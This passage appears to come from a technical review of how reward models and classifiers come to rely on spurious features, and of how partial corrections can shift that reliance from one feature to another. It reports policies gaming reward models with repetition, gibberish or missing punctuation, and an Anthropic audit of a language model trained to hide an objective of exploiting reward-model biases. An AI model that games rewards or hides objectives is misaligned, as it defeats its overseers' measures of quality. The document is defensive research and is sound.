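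| Reward model | What it rewarded | Success, human judges | Success, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Gibberish in the middle of long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | Text without punctuation | 79% | 82% |

The human judges rated ordinary policy training, run for three times the best number of steps, as successful in only 18 to 24 percent of cases. The resulting responses were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. These quirks may be more useful than gibberish to someone looking for spurious features, because many deployed assistants have drifted into excessive formatting and few would drift into gibberish.

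The attack is unlikely to find features that raise the scores from both reward models. If both add 0.2 for a nautical metaphor and λ is 10, using one changes the attacking policy's reward by 0.2 − 2.0 = −1.8, so training teaches the policy to avoid such metaphors. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss responses that all the reward models wrongly score highly. As with ensembles, it is most likely to miss biases that come from annotators, especially when the two models differ only in random seed, as in some of the experiments.

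Small biases are also hard to find this way because disagreement between two reward models is a good sign of gross failures but a poor sign of a slight preference for a word or style. Among ordinary responses, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). Among the attacking policy's responses, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70.

The examples are useful for training even when nobody can describe what is wrong with them. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs in which an ordinary response is preferred to an adversarial one, trained a new reward model and repeated the attack. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, and policies improved for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell. The process took about three times as much computing as standard training. Adding more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results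 worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety. Once an attacking policy has found one flaw, its training does little to push it towards a second.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model to steer text generation towards responses that it scores wrongly, then adds those responses to its training data. With the HH-RLHF data, this increased the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, while RRM's swapped responses increased it to 340,296. The retrained reward models were more robust on average than RRM's to changes in the responses that should not have affected which one was better. The evaluation covered four types of change chosen in advance, so it does not show how many unlisted features the search reached.

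### What each search can miss

A search can miss a spurious feature because the feature is missing from the samples, because nobody can describe it briefly, or because the judge is also biased toward it. The table compares the main methods on each point.

| Method | Feature missing from the samples | Feature with no short description | Feature the judge also likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' search | Finds it only as a variation on another candidate | Misses it | Misses it |
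| ARGO | Misses it | Misses it | May list it, but a person must recognise it as a bias |
| WIMHF | Misses it | Drops it when the description fails the check | May list it, but a person must recognise it as a bias |
| UNMASK | Misses it | Finds it only if a one-line program can detect it | May list it, but a person must recognise it as a bias |
| Adversarial policy | Can write it | Finds examples without a description | Learns to avoid it if the second reward model likes it |

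Sampling more responses helps with the first problem, but slowly. If one response in 1,000 contains a certain word, a batch of 50 will include it about 5 percent of the time. Even then, a language model would have to pick it out from everything else in the response. Samples from a policy that has already trained against the reward are a better source, because training makes rewarded features more common. OpenAI's comparison of training outputs with and without "goblin" used such samples, although by then the habit had spread.

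Some spurious features have no short description. For example, Fein and colleagues found that rewards vary with how closely a text resembles the writing of particular language models. They found this by computing how probable each text was under other models. A language model asked to compare two responses would probably not propose this resemblance as a feature, and a rewriter could not add or remove it with a small edit.

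The judge's own biases are the most serious of the three problems, since they can hide a feature that is common and easy to describe. In the attack on Llama-Nemotron, people confirmed 83 percent of the successes and Llama 405B only 24 percent, partly because a language-model judge had to give the same verdict with the responses in either order. Language models are also known to favor confident answers and bold text, and human judges may favor bold text too. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as it is capable and aligned. That is surely right for triple spaces, but bold text added 1.04 to Skywork's reward on how-to guides, and a judge that also favored it would have kept it off the list of biases.

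### An audit with a known answer

Real reward models come without a list of their spurious features, so nobody can say what share of them a search has found. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic set up a search with a known answer, though the target was a language model's hidden objective rather than a reward model's spurious features. They taught the language model about supposed errors in reward models and then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had only been taught about. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained.

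Three of the four teams looking for a model's hidden objective found that it was to exploit biases in reward models. These three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to reveal the objective, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective. Only one team worked under that restriction, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The task was also easier in one respect than finding a spurious feature in a real reward, because the training data included documents that described the biases in plain words. In preference data, a bias appears only as a pattern in which responses are preferred.

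## Why removing one spurious feature can increase reliance on another

Any search for spurious features is likely to miss some, so a correction usually removes only some of them. Researchers have measured the effects of this partial correction in image classifiers, where they could add several spurious features and control how often each one matched the label.

### Two spurious features in one dataset

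*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset where the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture also has an urban or country background, such as an alley or a forest road, and an urban or country object beside the car, such as a fireplug or a cow. In the training data, the background and the object each match the type of car 95 percent of the time. They match independently, so both mislead in only 0.25 percent of the training pictures, about 20 out of 8,000.

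The table compares ordinary training with a method that resamples the pictures to break the correlations the researchers have labelled. The last three columns show the percentage-point change in accuracy from the column before them.

| Training | Accuracy on the usual mix | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
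| Resampled, backgrounds labelled | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Resampled, objects labelled | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Resampled, both labelled | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

With only the objects labelled, the classifier stopped losing accuracy on pictures with misleading objects, but its accuracy on pictures with a misleading background fell from about 82 to 33 percent. Labelling only the backgrounds did similar damage to accuracy on pictures with misleading objects. Labelling both fixed both problems, but this method had to discard nearly all the pictures to balance the eight combinations. Another method that used both sets of labels kept 89.0 percent accuracy and lost at most 2.2 points on any combination.

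Methods that infer the spurious feature from a classifier's mistakes had the same problem. After one pass through the data, an ordinary classifier's predictions matched the background 82.6 percent of the time and the object 60.6 percent. After two passes, both figures were about 71 percent. Environment inference based on the one-pass classifier reduced the accuracy loss from misleading backgrounds to 4.2 points but raised the loss from misleading objects to 24.7. With the two-pass classifier, the losses were 21.5 points for backgrounds and 6.8 for objects. One extra pass through the data therefore changed which feature the method corrected.

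Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Their method trains a separate final layer for each known feature. It reduced all three losses to 5.9 points or less, but a developer has to list the features first.

Khani and Liang (2020) had already proved, in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, that removing one spurious feature can make a linear regression more susceptible to others, even in balanced data, if the model has more parameters than examples. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for several spurious features at once, still described the effect of interactions between such features as unknown.

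### How removing a feature takes away support

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that a classifier's gap on misleading backgrounds can widen even if the weight it gives backgrounds stays the same. A wider gap therefore doesn't prove that the classifier now gives backgrounds more weight.

The theory concerns a linear classifier with a yes-or-no label, one core feature that ought to decide the answer, and several spurious ones. The features are independent once the label is known. If a feature agrees with the label with probability u in training, its salience is

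s = log(u / (1 − u)).

With unlimited data, logistic regression adds up the evidence from each feature, and the salience is how much each one contributes. Removing a spurious feature means editing every training example so that the feature is random, which makes u one half and s zero. The other saliences don't change. For cases in which the core feature is right, the classifier's margin is

M = s_core + Σ s_j (remaining features that agree with the label) − Σ s_j (remaining features that mislead),

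and the classifier is correct if and only if M is greater than zero.

Suppose the core feature matches the label 95 percent of the time (salience 2.94), spurious feature A 90 percent (2.20), and spurious feature B 97 percent (3.48). The table gives the margin for each kind of case.

| Misleading features | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +8.62 | +6.42 | +5.14 | +2.94 |
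| Only A | +4.22 | +6.42 | +0.75 | +2.94 |
| Only B | +1.67 | −0.53 | +5.14 | +2.94 |
| Both | −2.73 | −0.53 | +0.75 | +2.94 |

Where only B misleads, the classifier is right at first because the core and A together outweigh B. Once A is removed, the core alone is too weak to outweigh B, and the classifier gets those cases wrong. Removing A still improves the worst margin in the table from −2.73 to −0.53. In general, the classifier stops getting a group of cases right if the removed feature was helping there and the group's margin was positive but no larger than the feature's salience. Removing a spurious feature never lowers the worst group's margin, because every remaining spurious feature misleads in that group.

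The example also shows that "reliance" can mean either a feature's weight or its effect on the classifier's answers. Before the correction, the classifier is right whenever at least two of the three features agree with the label. Removing A leaves B's weight at 3.48, but B now outweighs the core, so the classifier follows B in every case.

Removing B alone is enough to fix every group in the table, because the core feature outweighs the spurious features that remain. A developer doesn't have to remove every spurious feature, only enough that the core's salience exceeds the combined salience of the rest, and removing the most salient ones first takes the fewest removals. Accuracy on data like the original training set could mislead a developer about which feature to remove. On such data, the uncorrected classifier is right 99.1 percent of the time, the one without A 97.0 percent and the one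 without B 95.0 percent. A developer who compared the two corrections this way would remove A, and the classifier would still follow B.

### Faulty edits

An automatic editor will sometimes change the core feature along with the spurious one, and the example then keeps a label that is no longer right. In reward modelling, an edit meant to shorten an answer might drop a fact the user needed. (Crome's edits can do the reverse and change spurious features along with quality.)

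Let δ be the share of training examples with a faulty edit. If the core agreed with the label with probability p before, it now agrees with probability p − δ(2p − 1). For every group to stay correct, the core must still outweigh the remaining spurious features, which gives the limit

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1),

where R is the total salience of those features. With only B removed, the core's agreement has to stay above A's 90 percent, so the limit is (0.95 − 0.90)/0.90, or about 5.6 percent. With both removed, the core only has to do better than chance and the limit is 50 percent. With only A removed there is no tolerance at all, because some groups fail even with perfect edits.

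Far fewer faults can be enough if the core and the remaining spurious features agree with the label in every genuine example. The core is then wrong only in faulty edits, and a classifier trained until it fits every example can end up ignoring the core. In Alavi's simulation, one faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy in the worst group to zero after 873 training steps. A sufficiently strong penalty on large weights prevented this. This extreme case is unlikely in preference data, which has many genuine examples where these features disagree with the label.

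Alavi also tested faulty edits on photographs of birds. The classifier had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the spurious features were the background and a watermark. A faulty edit pasted in a bird of the other kind without changing the label. With 5 percent faulty edits, accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4 to 63.4 percent if only the background had been corrected, and from 98.2 to 96.8 percent if both features had been.

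The formula had predicted limits of 10 and 50 percent for these two settings, which were far too high. Only 21 percent of the birds were waterbirds, so the classifier could gain accuracy by guessing "landbird". Allowing for this imbalance lowers the limits to about 3 and 21 percent, close to where accuracy broke down, though Alavi derived the adjustment after seeing the failure. In another experiment, with small pictures of cats and dogs, accuracy fell gradually as faults increased, with no sharp limit.

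In the bird experiment, faulty edits did more harm when training on counterfactual pairs included a penalty for scoring the original and edited pictures differently. With both features corrected and 10 percent of edits faulty, worst-group accuracy was 85.9 percent with the penalty and 96.9 percent without it. Checking 50 edits of each type was enough to catch the type that swapped birds. Skipping this check lowered worst-group accuracy from 98.2 to 85.6 percent.

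### Which features a search finds first

Alavi's procedure, PEEL, tries candidate edits and measures how far each one moves the classifier's score. It compares these changes with those from edits known to be irrelevant, corrects the features that stand out, retrains and repeats. In the linear theory, randomising a feature moves the score by the feature's salience on average, so B (3.48) ranks ahead of A (2.20). Following this order also reaches sufficient coverage with the fewest corrections.

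Counting how often an edit changes the classifier's answer, rather than measuring the change in its score, can miss features when several support the same answer. Suppose the core has a salience of 1.0 and two spurious features have 0.8 each, in training data where all three always agree with the label. Reversing either spurious feature leaves a margin of 1.0, so no single edit changes an answer. Reversing both gives a margin of −0.6, which changes the answer. In an experiment with eight planted features, a test based on changed answers found nothing in three of five runs, while the test based on scores found all eight in every run.

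A developer can use the more sensitive test on a reward model. Kim and colleagues' test for length bias looks for reversed choices, so it could miss a length bonus in pairs where formatting or tone also favours the longer response.

PEEL still needs good candidates. It reached 98.2 percent worst-group accuracy on the birds when the researcher supplied exact edits, but 78.9 percent when language and image models proposed the features and made the edits. Ordinary training reached 66.5 percent. The automatic edits rarely damaged the bird, but across three datasets only 14 to 43 percent of the accepted edits changed the background type.

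The search did worse on text. Classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another are known to rely on shared words and negation. When a language model guided the search by reading the classifier's mistakes, the search confirmed almost only features of style, such as sentence complexity. On a test set where shared words mislead, the resulting classifier scored 62.8 percent, compared with 64.7 percent for training on all twelve available kinds of rewrite without a search and 59.0 percent for ordinary training. None of the searches proposed word overlap, which, like sycophancy, is a relation between two texts.

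### Lost support in trained networks

In simulations of the linear model with 100,000 examples, the rule for M gave the wrong outcome for only 0.39 percent of 7,680 groups. When Alavi edited only half of the examples rather than all of them, the corrected features kept some weight and only 35 percent of the predicted losses occurred. Methods for reward models often mix edited examples with the originals, as RRM and Crome do, so they may remove a feature less completely and cause less of this harm.

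The predictions mostly held for deep networks classifying cat and dog pictures with four planted features: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Removing a feature that had been helping, while another still misled the network, lowered accuracy by 32.7 percentage points on average. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6 percent had the predicted sign.

But removing only some of the planted features helped the worst group very little. Its accuracy stayed at or below 22.1 percent until the last feature was removed, then rose to 70.9 percent. The theory predicts this pattern because the animal's shape was a weaker signal than any of the planted features. The theory also predicts that removing another feature would not affect groups whose misleading features were already gone, but those groups lost 8.5 points of accuracy on average. The planted features had been helping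 the network classify pictures in which it could not recognise the animal.

The problem gets worse with more spurious features. When eight were planted and four of them were removed, accuracy fell from 89.7 to 47.3 percent on pictures where only some of the other four were misleading. Learning to ignore the first four did not help the network ignore the rest.

The bird photographs make it possible to distinguish lost support from a real increase in weight. Alavi trained CLIP, a large pretrained image model, in two ways, by adjusting the whole network or only its final layer. The table shows what happened to the feature left in place.

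| Part trained | Feature removed | Accuracy where only the other feature misleads | Effect of the other feature on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | Background | 96.2% → 89.5% | 5.6 → 4.9 |
| Final layer | Watermark | 94.5% → 84.2% | 5.5 → 5.6 |
| Whole network | Background | 98.4% → 94.8% | 2.6 → 4.0 |
| Whole network | Watermark | 96.2% → 90.1% | 2.6 → 4.1 |

When only the final layer was trained, which makes the model linear in fixed features, the remaining spurious feature's effect on the score rose little, if at all, but accuracy still fell. This largely matches the loss of support that the theory describes. When the whole network was trained, the remaining feature also affected the score more than before. The exact increases mean little because the scale of the scores varies between training runs.

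The effect was clearer with the cats and dogs. In one of five runs, the grating at first moved the network's score by only 0.08, but after the other three features were removed, it moved the score by 2.97. A developer who had tested for the grating only at the start would have dismissed it. The same could happen with a reward model, so the results of an audit may no longer hold after a correction.

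### From classifiers to rewards

As with a classifier, removing a spurious feature from a reward model that compares two answers can make it wrong where it used to be right. Suppose the better answer is shorter but has a list, and the reward model gives bonuses for both length and lists. The list bonus may be what puts the better answer ahead. If a developer removes it, the unchanged length bonus can put the worse answer ahead.

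The theory's numbers do not carry over to reward models, partly because a reward model is not linear in a handful of separate features and fine-tuning can change what the network represents, as it seems to have done with CLIP. Li and colleagues also found that some corrections directly strengthened another feature. Redrawing photographs in different styles to stop classifiers from relying on texture left watermarks at least as visible as before, and the classifier relied on them more.

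The assumption that features are independent once the label is known is even less realistic. Long answers tend to have more lists, and both may accompany better content. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes two ways spurious features gain weight when a language model learns from preferences. They can predict the preferred answer on average, or they can correlate with features that matter and pick up some of those features' predictive power.

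When features are correlated, there can be a real transfer of weight from one to another, which cannot happen in Alavi's logistic model. Suppose lists and bold type always appear together, and a response with both beats an equally good one with neither 73 percent of the time. The total bonus is 1.0, which a reward model might split evenly between the two features. If a developer now edits the training responses so that lists appear at random, bold type still predicts the winner 73 percent of the time. The best-fitting reward then gives lists nothing and bold type the full 1.0, double its earlier bonus.

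The theory also doesn't model an optimiser that searches for new responses. A classifier is given its cases, and in the worked example B misleads in only 3 percent of them. But a policy generates its own responses, so if it can add B to any answer, the rare cases in which B outweighs the core can become the usual ones.

Even the improvement in the worst group may then matter little. If the margin of −0.53 is read as a difference in reward, the worse response still scores 0.53 higher than the better one. The optimal KL-regularised policy with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the worse response over the better one by about 200. A test on a fixed set of pictures or answers cannot show whether a real policy would find and exploit B, because that depends on what the policy can easily write. If it did exploit B and true quality did not improve, that would be bias substitution.
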